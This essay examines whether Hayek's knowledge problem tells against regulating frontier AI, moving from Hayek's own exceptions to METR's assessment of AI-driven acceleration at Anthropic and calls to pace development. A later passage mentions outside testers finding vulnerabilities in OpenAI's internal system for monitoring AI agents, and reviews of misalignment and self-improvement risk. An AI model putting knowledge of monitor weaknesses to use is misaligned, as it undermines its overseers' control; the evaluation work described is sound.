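The proposals Thierer opposes have little in common apart from government involvement. They include moratoria under global treaties, "kill switches" that would let a government take control of AI systems, nationalisation, public stakes in leading companies, and licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He also complains about more than 1,800 state bills. Nationalisation comes close to central planning, and licensing can amount to a series of commands, but state laws are usually general rules.

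Thierer had allowed for such rules three months earlier, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. That essay responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the government to own half of each large AI company, and to officials who had reportedly discussed taking shares. Thierer replies that markets are "a discovery process". Under public ownership, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses are acceptable. He observes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. A government picking winners then could hardly have chosen them.

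This is Hayek's argument about discovery, and it works well against nationalisation. But most of the essay is about political motives. Thierer recalls the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. Its own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, concluded that the airlines had captured it, and he worked to abolish it. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. These are serious warnings, but they do not depend on the knowledge problem, which Hayek posed on the assumption that officials were honest. Thierer recommends broad taxes or "generally applicable regulations" as the sensible alternative to public ownership. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his long-held position in similar terms: experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat,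 and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

### Supply chains and user feedback

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in a 2021 essay, *Harms of AI*, that markets leave out many of AI's social costs. Marinho (2025) replied in the Brazilian journal *MISES* with *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial* ("The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence"). According to Marinho, Acemoglu wants specialised agencies, safety standards and limits on high-risk uses before the harm becomes irreversible.

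Marinho's main evidence is AI's supply chain. The lithium comes from Chile, Australia and Argentina, and the cobalt mostly from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Taiwanese firms make many of the advanced chips, other firms design them, and programmers worldwide write the software. Each stage requires its own expertise, much as Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil* argues that nobody knows how to make even a pencil from scratch. Marinho concludes that no authority could know enough to regulate every aspect of AI.

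That is surely correct, but it answers a proposal Acemoglu did not make, at least in Marinho's own summary. An agency can test a finished model without understanding cobalt mining, just as an inspector can test brakes without understanding steelmaking. Marinho argues more convincingly that regulators lack developers' tacit knowledge and cannot foresee every use of a model. A regulator who has never trained a model may well write a test that misses the real danger or that every model passes.

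Marinho's example is Brazil's computing law of the 1980s, which reserved the home market for Brazilian manufacturers and, in his account, left customers with obsolete machines. The example is a good warning against letting governments choose who may build a technology, but the law had nothing to do with safety. He also mentions preliminary evidence that lightly regulated countries attract more AI investment, but he gives no figures, and investment does not measure safety. He wants companies to answer in court for harm after it happens rather than be regulated in advance, and he relies on competition and the fear of a bad reputation to keep them careful.

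The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, from December 2025, relies more on how quickly users find problems. The writer was responding to reports that President Trump would replace state AI laws with a single federal standard. The writer considers Hayek's argument "decisive" for AI because AI products change weekly and companies learn from billions of queries and millions of corrections. If a product misleads or harms people, its maker has to fix it or lose customers. The writer calls this regulation "by consent, not compulsion".

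This argument is persuasive for ordinary faults. If a chatbot keeps getting recipes wrong, its users will notice before any agency does, and they can leave. The argument is less persuasive for the essay's own example, in which a teenager becomes obsessed with an AI companion and suffers for it, the public protests, and the company has to respond. By then the teenager has already been harmed. Some of the protest also comes from people who never used the product, and it reaches the company through the news and social media, which officials can follow just as well.

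The essay also makes a good argument about mistakes that nobody sees. If an agency approves something dangerous, people blame it. If it blocks a useful medical tool, the patients who would have benefited never find out. Officials therefore lean towards caution and don't learn when they have been too cautious. The writer's historical parallel is American broadcasting, where federal licensing left three networks dominant until cable television grew. The writer describes cable as outside the regulator's reach, but the Federal Communications Commission regulated it from the 1960s and held back its growth for years, which rather strengthens the point.

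The remedy is hard to reconcile with the argument. The writer praises the states as laboratories of democracy, but asks Congress to stop them from restricting the training or use of AI and to give federal agencies no new powers. Congress would then be making one decision for the whole country and ending the states' experiments.

### Knowledge and power

Verdon has continued to make the accelerationist case, and much of the recent debate is about who will control AI. In December 2024, Reason ran a headline asking whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the constitutional right to bear arms. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, posted in April 2026, Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Buterin defended a rival position, d/acc, which calls for more careful acceleration to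 avoid both concentrated power and loss of control, according to the programme notes to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview, Verdon returned to proposals for a pause and to the charge that people who fear AI would centralise power.

Concentrated power and regulators' ignorance are separate objections to steering AI. A government that knew everything about AI might be more dangerous as a result, and one that knew very little could still do great damage if it alone controlled the most capable models. Private companies can also concentrate power, so someone who fears this might support rules that keep any single company from dominating AI, but someone who thought regulators hopelessly ignorant would reject those rules.

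### The argument as premises and a conclusion

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step, so the version below combines their best points. It avoids the word "centralised" and doesn't assume that governments know nothing.

1. The knowledge that bears on how AI should develop is scattered among developers, users and investors. Much of it is local, hard to put into words or soon out of date.
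2. A government cannot collect this knowledge quickly enough, or in enough detail, to act on it.
3. Some of the knowledge does not exist yet, and people will discover it only by building and using AI systems.
4. A government that steers without this knowledge will make costly mistakes, and it will be slow to correct them because nobody sees the inventions it has prevented.
5. Developers, customers and courts will notice and correct harmful mistakes sooner and at lower cost.

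Conclusion: steering AI will do more harm than leaving its development to markets and courts.

The conclusion covers every meaning of steering, but most of the premises do not.

| Premise | Central planning | Choosing the research path | General rules | Case-by-case commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge is scattered | Applies fully | Applies fully | Applies a little | Applies in part |
| 2. Government cannot collect it | Applies fully | Applies largely | Applies a little | Applies in part |
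| 3. People discover some of it only by trying | Applies fully | Applies fully | Applies if the rule bans the trial | Applies when the agency refuses |
| 4. Mistakes are costly and hard to see | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| 5. Markets and courts do better | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

The first two premises largely don't apply to general rules, because developers can use their own knowledge to comply with such rules. They apply more strongly to an agency that decides case by case. The agency can demand test results, but a company's staff may know things about how a model fails that they cannot write down. For this reason, *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), a blog post on the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes engineers and safety researchers as Hayek's "man on the spot".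 In that dispute, the argument supports leaving safety decisions to the company rather than the government. It would be a weaker argument against regulation if those same engineers and researchers asked for rules.

The premise about discovery provides the best argument against choosing a research path. If a government forbids one type of AI system, nobody learns whether it would have been safer than the rest. A ban on training very large models has the same drawback. Requiring developers to test a model before release delays this learning but doesn't prevent it.

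Any kind of steering can lead to serious mistakes, as some people who favour governing AI acknowledge. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect effective regulation of AI to be unusually difficult, even compared with earlier technologies. They recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off, while it kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. The agency forecast badly, but it erred by expecting too little change, and a government that makes the same mistake about AI will respond too late. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, also takes the critics seriously in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She found that Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which Thierer had recommended, explained much of the hostility to AI safety proposals. Postrel contrasts people who trust open-ended experiment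 with people who want stability or control, and Toner thinks this contrast helps people criticise the more controversial proposals more clearly.

The conclusion therefore depends most on the last premise, that markets and courts will do better. Without it, the argument shows only that governments make mistakes, and a society may still prefer a clumsy rule to a disaster. The premise is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the customer pays the penalty, can complain or sue, and can use a different chatbot next year. It is much less plausible for a model that helps someone release a pathogen, because most of the victims would not be its customers, and the company might not have the money to compensate them. The writers who use Hayek make exceptions for some such cases. Thierer makes an exception to "permissionless innovation" for concrete, near-term threats, and The Daily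 Economy accepts regulation where people demonstrably use AI as a weapon of war or modify it for crime. Both exceptions require somebody to recognise the threat in time.

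## What did Hayek think governments may regulate?

Hayek made his own exceptions, some of them broader. He thought a government could ban poisonous substances, license people who sell firearms, and protect the public against floods and epidemics. He also called "laissez faire" a misleading description of what he believed. He worked out these views in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), written to warn British socialists about central planning; *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), on the principles of a free society; and the three volumes of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), on how law develops and how it can restrain governments.

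### Prices and methods of production

In 1944 Hayek opposed all controls on the price or quantity of particular goods, because they stop prices from reflecting every relevant change and so mislead the people who rely on those prices. He had no such objection to limits on how people produce things. He thought a government may ban certain poisonous substances or require precautions in their use, limit working hours, and require sanitary arrangements. These rules had to affect all potential producers equally, and the government could not use them to control prices or quantities indirectly. If a rule met those conditions, the only remaining question was whether its advantages exceeded its social costs. Hayek granted that such rules make production more expensive, but thought they "may be well worth while".

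The tin market shows why Hayek treated prices and methods so differently. After the flood left only two tonnes of tin, the cannery would pay up to $35,000 for one rather than switch to glass jars. Suppose a law requires canneries to coat the inside of their tins, to keep metal out of the food, and the coating costs $15,000 for every tonne of tin. The cannery will then pay only up to $20,000 for a tonne. The pewter workshop, which will pay up to $24,000, gets a tonne, and the cannery switches to jars. The legislators didn't have to work this out or even know that the workshop existed. With a cap on the price of tin, somebody would have had to decide which firm went without.

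In 1960, Hayek emphasized the problem of officials deciding who gets a material such as tin. No general rule can settle whether solder matters more than canned food, so an official has to judge, and the official's opinion replaces the buyers' bids. But Hayek wrote that a market can adapt to "almost any general prohibition or regulation" as long as prices can still move.

Hayek used the phosphorus match as an example. White phosphorus destroyed the jawbones of many workers in match factories. A government might ban such matches or allow them with precautions. Hayek said it should decide by comparing the total costs with the gain, and that an appeal to economic freedom could not settle the matter.

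### Damage that prices miss

Hayek thought private property works well only if owners benefit from all the good their property does and pay for all the damage. In 1944 he named cases in which no legal arrangement could ensure this, such as deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories. A factory owner cannot confine the smoke to the factory's own land or to neighbours who have accepted payment for tolerating it, so the owner's accounts leave out part of the cost. Hayek wrote that in such cases "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism", by which he meant direct regulation by authority. He added that this was no reason to suppress competition where it works. For example, a government can restrict the smoke from an ironworks without setting the price of iron.

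This passage limits how far the knowledge problem counts against regulation. Officials who regulate smoke know little about any particular factory, as Hayek would expect. But the price of iron doesn't reflect the harm to the neighbours' lungs, so leaving the matter to the market would not make up for what the officials don't know. The same would be true of any AI dangers that are like smoke.

Hayek returned to the subject in 1979, in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He explained that the owner of a movable object usually controls most of its effects, good or bad, whereas what people do on their land often affects the land next door. He mentioned air and water pollution. He also listed services that markets fail to supply because nobody can charge for them, including protection against epidemics, floods and avalanches.

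Suppose a dam would cost $1 million and save each of 1,000 households $3,000 in flood damage. Each household's share would be $1,000, so all would gain from building it. But a household that refuses to pay keeps its $1,000, reduces the fund by only a thousandth, and still gets the protection if the others pay. If most households think this way, nobody builds the dam. Hayek concluded that it can be rational for people to agree to compulsion, provided it applies to everyone. He therefore rejected the "minimal state", which only enforces the law and defends the country.

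In 1944 he had also written that communal action that can mitigate a disaster "should undoubtedly be taken" when people can neither guard against the disaster nor provide for its consequences. That sentence comes from a chapter on economic security, straight after a remark about helping the victims of earthquakes and floods, and it mainly supports insurance and relief. It does not by itself justify regulating an industry that might cause a disaster. Hayek's remark about protecting people against epidemics and his passage on smoke, which concerns harm that people do to one another, are a better basis for prevention.

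### Why a general rule needs less knowledge

Hayek cared as much about how a government acts as about what it regulates. His test was the rule of law, which he took to mean that a government follows rules it has fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its power. Ealy, in *The Evolution of Rule of Law in Hayek's Thought, 1935-1955*, traces this ideal back to Hayek's work on central planning. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek compared general rules to the Highway Code, the British rules for road users, and compared commands to orders that tell people where to go.

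Legislators who require drivers to stop at red lights need to know that cars collide at crossings and roughly how lights would help, but not who is on the road or why. An official who directed the traffic by command would need to know every driver's destination and the state of every road, have some way to rank the journeys, and do it all again the next morning. Under the rule, drivers use that knowledge themselves. A driver who hears that a bridge has closed can take another road without asking anybody.

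Hayek listed decisions that a planner has to make, such as how many pigs to raise, how many buses to run and what shoes should cost. These decisions depend on the circumstances of the moment, so no principle announced years earlier could settle them. Other people cannot predict them, so the more the state plans, the harder it becomes for everyone else to plan. But Hayek thought building regulations and factory laws, even foolish ones, were compatible with a free economy if legislators meant them to last and did not use them to favour or harm particular people.

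Hayek even saw an advantage in lawmakers' ignorance, because legislators who can't tell whom a rule will help cannot use it to favour anyone. Such ignorance is harder to achieve in an industry with only a few firms. A rule about the largest AI models, for instance, would affect companies that any legislator could name. Hayek admitted that the distinction between rules and commands blurs in practice as a law's immediate effects on known people become more important. He also later questioned his best-known example, traffic rules. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he called it misleading to cite them as universal rules of conduct, because they govern only the use of roads that the government provides.

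A general rule still requires some knowledge, though some rules require more than others. Hayek observed that it doesn't matter whether people drive on the left or the right as long as they all do the same. But a safety rule has to be right as well as uniform. A law on steam boilers is useless if it allows boilers that burst, so its drafters need to know how much pressure steel can take. This is scientific knowledge, which Hayek thought experts might well have. If nobody has it yet, the rule may be mistaken, and a mistaken general rule can do more harm than a mistaken command because it imposes the same error on every firm.

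### Discretion, licences and emergencies

Hayek distrusted official discretion. If a law tells an agency to do whatever is "fair" or "reasonable", the agency in effect decides each case for itself. A law can also let a board do as it pleases, which makes everything the board does legal even though the board follows no rule.

By 1960 Hayek accepted that some discretion is unavoidable. Officials may have to kill a farmer's cattle to stop a contagious disease, pull down houses in the path of a fire or close an infected well, and no legislature can name the farm, house or well beforehand. As a safeguard, he held that an independent court must be able to decide whether the officials had the right to act and whether the law required exactly what they did. He thought this was usually workable, and quoted a specialist in administrative law who had found, about thirty years earlier, that British factory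 laws relied almost entirely on general rules.

He took the same approach to licences. An agency must grant a licence to everyone who meets the published conditions, and may not refuse one because it thinks a district already has enough shops. Rejected applicants must be able to go to court. Hayek doubted that even doctors needed licences, since a law against falsely claiming the title might be enough. Yet he found it "both desirable and unobjectionable" to let only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities sell poisons or firearms. No examination measures moral qualities very well, so this concession leaves officials more room for judgment than his principle suggests.

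Hayek thought a government may curtail free speech or take somebody's land in exceptional cases. He wanted the law to define those cases in advance, a court to review each decision, and the government to fully compensate anyone it harms. The compensation is meant to restrain officials, who he thought tend to overrate their current goal. For example, a council that has to pay $300,000 for each house it demolishes will demolish one only if it expects to save much more than that. Hayek did not require compensation for general safety rules.

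Hayek was still wary of emergency powers. *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty* (2026), an introduction published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, quotes his remark that emergencies "have always been the pretext" for eroding individual liberty. It adds that governments have kept many of the powers they assumed after the 2008 financial crisis and during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Custom, courts and legislation

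Marinho wanted courts to deal with AI's harms after they occur, and Hayek's later work gives that view some support. In his earlier books, as the IEA introduction explains, Hayek preferred firm, codified principles. The Italian legal scholar Bruno Leoni then convinced him that a code soon becomes outdated. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek praised law that judges build up from custom, case by case. When two traders have a dispute, for example, the judge asks what each could reasonably have expected, given how people in the trade normally behave. Such law grows without a designer, out of practices that many people have found useful, much as a language does.

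Even so, Hayek gave several reasons why legislatures must sometimes correct case law. Judges follow precedent, so a mistaken line of decisions is hard to reverse. Judges may also share the views of one side, which he thought had long distorted the law on landlords and tenants and on masters and servants. He suspected a similar bias in the law governing organised business and its customers. A judge who changes a rule applies the new rule to people who acted under the old one, whereas a legislature can announce a change before it takes effect. Case law may also develop too slowly to adapt to "wholly new circumstances".

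That last reason matters most for a new technology, because a court usually considers a danger only after it has harmed somebody who then sues. The Hayek scholar Cento Veljanovski, whose criticisms the IEA introduction summarises, adds that judges also have imperfect knowledge and that precedent adapts poorly to rapid change in markets such as digital technology. The knowledge problem therefore doesn't favour courts over legislatures as clearly as it favours markets over planners.

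Hayek also wanted governments to supply things that help markets work, such as maps, statistics and standards of measurement. He included certificates of quality, a category in which the IEA introduction places building regulations, food standards and the control of dangerous goods. But he called government provision an "inferior method", which a society uses because the conditions for a market are missing. He preferred to let the government raise the money and competing firms do the work, and he wanted local authorities to handle whatever they could. He thought a government should never forbid others to offer the same service, because somebody may find a way to sell it. His example was radio, where special receivers might one day let stations charge listeners.

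### Hayek's warnings about regulation

A rule that passes Hayek's test can still be a bad rule. Hayek expected regulations of production techniques to be wise "only in exceptional cases". He argued that people almost always underestimate what such rules cost and can never fully account for the new developments that the rules prevent. If a law prescribes exactly how to make a match, nobody finds out whether there was a safer way. He therefore held that there was a strong presumption against these rules.

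This is probably the best support in Hayek's books for opponents of AI regulation, because it applies to general rules as well as commands. But it is only a presumption, which evidence can overcome. Phosphorus had injured match workers for decades, so a legislature could compare known injuries with the higher price of matches made without it. Hayek's other examples, such as poisons, fires and floods, are also familiar dangers. He offers little help in weighing a danger that nobody has yet experienced against the loss of possible future inventions.

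He also rejected any "Middle Way" between competition and central direction. Each is a method of coordinating a whole economy, and he thought mixing them would work worse than using either one consistently.

Hayek's argument is compatible with safety rules. In the same passage of *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that competition can bear some regulation and that he was attacking only planning that replaces competition. He considered planning *for* competition very necessary, and wrote that competition needs an "intelligently designed and continuously adjusted legal framework" as much as any other system does. He thought scholars had neglected this subject, and he saw strong arguments that flaws in corporate and patent law had destroyed competition in many fields.

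He worried more about the combined effect of many small measures. In a foreword of 1956, reprinted in *Hayek's prefaces to Road to Serfdom* (2013), he denied that he was against all improvement or experiment. He feared that impatient reformers would use administrative coercion where changing the general rules would achieve the same thing more slowly, and that they might drift into a planned economy few of them wanted. He asked people to apply the tests of the rule of law before committing themselves to "courses from which withdrawal may be difficult".

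Hayek's evidence came from Britain. In February 1947 the Labour government announced that in normal times a democratic people would not give up their freedom of choice to the state. Six months later it restored its legal power to direct workers into jobs, but never used that power. Hayek conceded that six years of Labour government had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. He argued, however, that the real change was in people's attitude to authority and might take one or two generations, which makes his warning hard to test.

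### The libertarian objection

Some libertarians think Hayek conceded far too much. According to Econlib (2009), the Volker Fund, which had given him a grant to write *The Constitution of Liberty*, asked the economist Murray Rothbard in 1958 for his opinion of the first fourteen chapters, and Rothbard replied with a hostile memo. In *Hayek's Road to Serfdom*, Walter Block (1996) goes through the concessions in Hayek's earlier book, *The Road to Serfdom*, one by one and calls Hayek "lukewarm, at best" in his support for free markets.

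Block objects, for instance, to limits on working hours. He thinks adults have a right to agree to any hours they like, and that hours fell because better technology made workers more productive. If a government had imposed a 40-hour week when people needed 80 hours to feed themselves, millions would have starved. That is a good reason not to credit laws with every improvement in working conditions. Block also thinks that a firm which exposes its workers to pollution must pay higher wages to attract them, so the workers have already been compensated. This argument holds only if the workers know about the danger, and rules on poisons are often needed because they don't.

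He also objects to disaster relief. He argues that people can reduce their risk by moving away from the Mississippi or out of southern California, so others should not have to pay for those who stay. That is a reasonable objection to subsidising houses on a flood plain, but moving offers much less protection against an epidemic.

Block's strongest criticism concerns externalities. He says that if a government may act whenever people benefit others without payment, it may subsidise soap, window boxes and smiles. Hayek's position partly answers this, because he wanted governments to act only where the gap between private and social costs becomes important, and only if the action is worth its cost. But both conditions are matters of judgment, and Block is right that Hayek provides no principle for setting the limit.

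Block denies that smoke pollution is a market failure. The law stops a man who dumps garbage on a neighbour's lawn, but it may not stop him if he burns the garbage first and lets the soot fall there. Block blames governments for failing to protect the neighbour's property. He cites Mises, who attributed such damage to loopholes in the system of private ownership. If the law closed those loopholes, polluters would have to pay, and nobody would need a substitute for prices.

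This remedy works when one factory dirties one garden. It works less well when soot comes from thousands of chimneys and no victim can show whose it was, or when the damage exceeds everything the polluter owns. Relying on lawsuits for the worst AI accidents has this second problem too. Block's alternative may also be stricter than Hayek's. He puts soot in the same class as theft and assault, and the law doesn't permit an assault whenever its benefits outweigh its harms. A court that applied Block's view might close factories that Hayek would have left open.

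## Who knows what about the risks of frontier AI?

Hayek conceded in 1945 that "suitably chosen experts" may have the best command of scientific knowledge. That matters for AI because a safety rule, like a law on steam boilers, has to rest on scientific knowledge. But Hayek added that relying on experts merely shifts the difficulty to choosing them. Even if choosing them were easy, he thought, that would solve only a small part of the wider problem, because so many decisions depend on local circumstances.

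In the same essay, Hayek writes that others can use a person's local knowledge either by leaving the decision to that person or by making it with the person's "active coöperation". A planner would need the cooperation of millions of people to run a whole economy the second way. To learn what the most capable AI models can do, a government might need the cooperation of only a few companies. But to learn how people use those models, whom the models harm and how to defend against them, it would need to hear from a great many people, and nobody yet knows the answers to some of the most important questions.

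### What only the developers know

The staff of a frontier AI company know how they trained a model, how it scored on internal tests, and what went wrong when they used it themselves. Everyone else usually has to wait until the company releases the model. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that by then the staff may already be using a newer model to help build its successor.

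People who study only released models can therefore misjudge how fast the technology is moving. Mowshowitz (2026) gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI). Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the company's unreleased models rule that out.

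Much of what developers know is what Hayek called knowledge of time and place, such as how last week's training run went. He assumed that such facts would be scattered among many people, but here a few companies have them on file, so a government could ask for them.

AI companies have reasons not to publish some of what they know. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned out far better than the previous trend suggested, the company credited its human researchers rather than help from AI. It had interviewed the people involved, and in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it called those interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research.

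### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic showed such evidence to a group of outsiders from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI itself.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw forecasts of a future model's performance.

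METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. These are tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that has to pass certain checks.

The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.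 METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic went from making one unit of progress a year to making two, for example, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the extra unit. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. METR also understood that AI could not yet do the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

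Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks.

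Outsiders can still reason from the published figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, does so in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If overall progress is twice as fast but computing power is growing no faster, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers find better methods by thinking and running experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allowed for the easiest improvements having already been made, and estimated very roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

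The two figures are close, but Cotra stresses that hers is very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption. Anthropic's records might show whether some of these assumptions are correct.

The assessment counts against the claim that a government cannot collect the knowledge it needs. With two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, METR reached an estimate that nobody could have made from public information, and it found that Anthropic had told the public too little. According to Brinsa, the company had publicly acknowledged in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than double. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below double. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR calculated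 a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close to double the company thought the speed-up was.

METR set out to answer two questions about the company's speed, and a rough answer was enough to correct the public account. A follower of Hayek could fairly object that fifteen interviews capture only part of what a company's staff know, and that some of that knowledge is tacit. This would matter a great deal if METR had wanted to run the company.

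### Choosing the experts

METR could not have done this work without Anthropic's permission. Hayek asked who selects the experts, and in this case the company chose its own examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators, and specifies that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR meets that standard better than most auditors do, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models.

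Access and independence are hard to combine. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

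Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators better access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on a document from Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication but did not, and redacted nothing. That month Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the six received company equipment and a place to work. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet repeat METR's assessment, though Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, is cited in the same article as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

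OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such visitors can find problems that a company has missed. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

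A review from May 2026 helps show why outside experts are useful. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests pointed the same way and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. Part of the evidence therefore came from the many people outside the company who were using the model and would probably have noticed such automation.

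Even when experts have seen the evidence, the company decides what to do about it. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic change its assessment.

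Governments have few sources of independent advice on frontier AI, because the people who understand the models best mostly work for the developers or depend on them for access. METR, for example, says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it also gives technical help to the European AI Office. This dependence is the strongest Hayekian objection to relying on experts here, because regulators who know only what the companies choose to show them are likely to regulate as the companies wish.

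This objection applies more to voluntary access than to regulation. A legislature can require companies to answer questions, as disclosure laws do, and to answer truthfully. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Congress could do this without revealing the training methods to competitors, but it would still need people able to understand the answers.

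### Developers who ask for limits

In July 2026, many of the people closest to frontier AI asked the American government for help controlling the pace of their own work. Opponents of regulation often say that people in this position know best.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted slightly fewer on 28 July, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control them.

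They want the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development, in case the world needs more time, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown. They say each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The households that would all have gained from a dam faced the same problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI says in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

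The chief executives went further in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later, ABC News said in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting this into practice would be harder. METR's finding, published in November, that Anthropic had doubled its speed does not show that Amodei was insincere, since most of the year METR measured came before his essay.

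There are good reasons to discount what the companies say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry set its own pace.

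Hayek would have had a similar objection. His 1945 essay described "the delegation of planning to organized industries, or, in other words, monopoly" as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. Chief executives who agreed among themselves how fast to develop AI would come close to this. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation instead. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include compulsory risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

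The employees' statement is harder to explain by self-interest. Many of the signatories presumably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, though some may also believe that new rules would favour their employer. The signatories are self-selected, and Google and Meta alone employ far more people who did not sign, so the statement doesn't show what most AI developers think. But it does show that many people with detailed knowledge of the technology, including some of the most senior, don't think their companies can be relied on to slow down without help.

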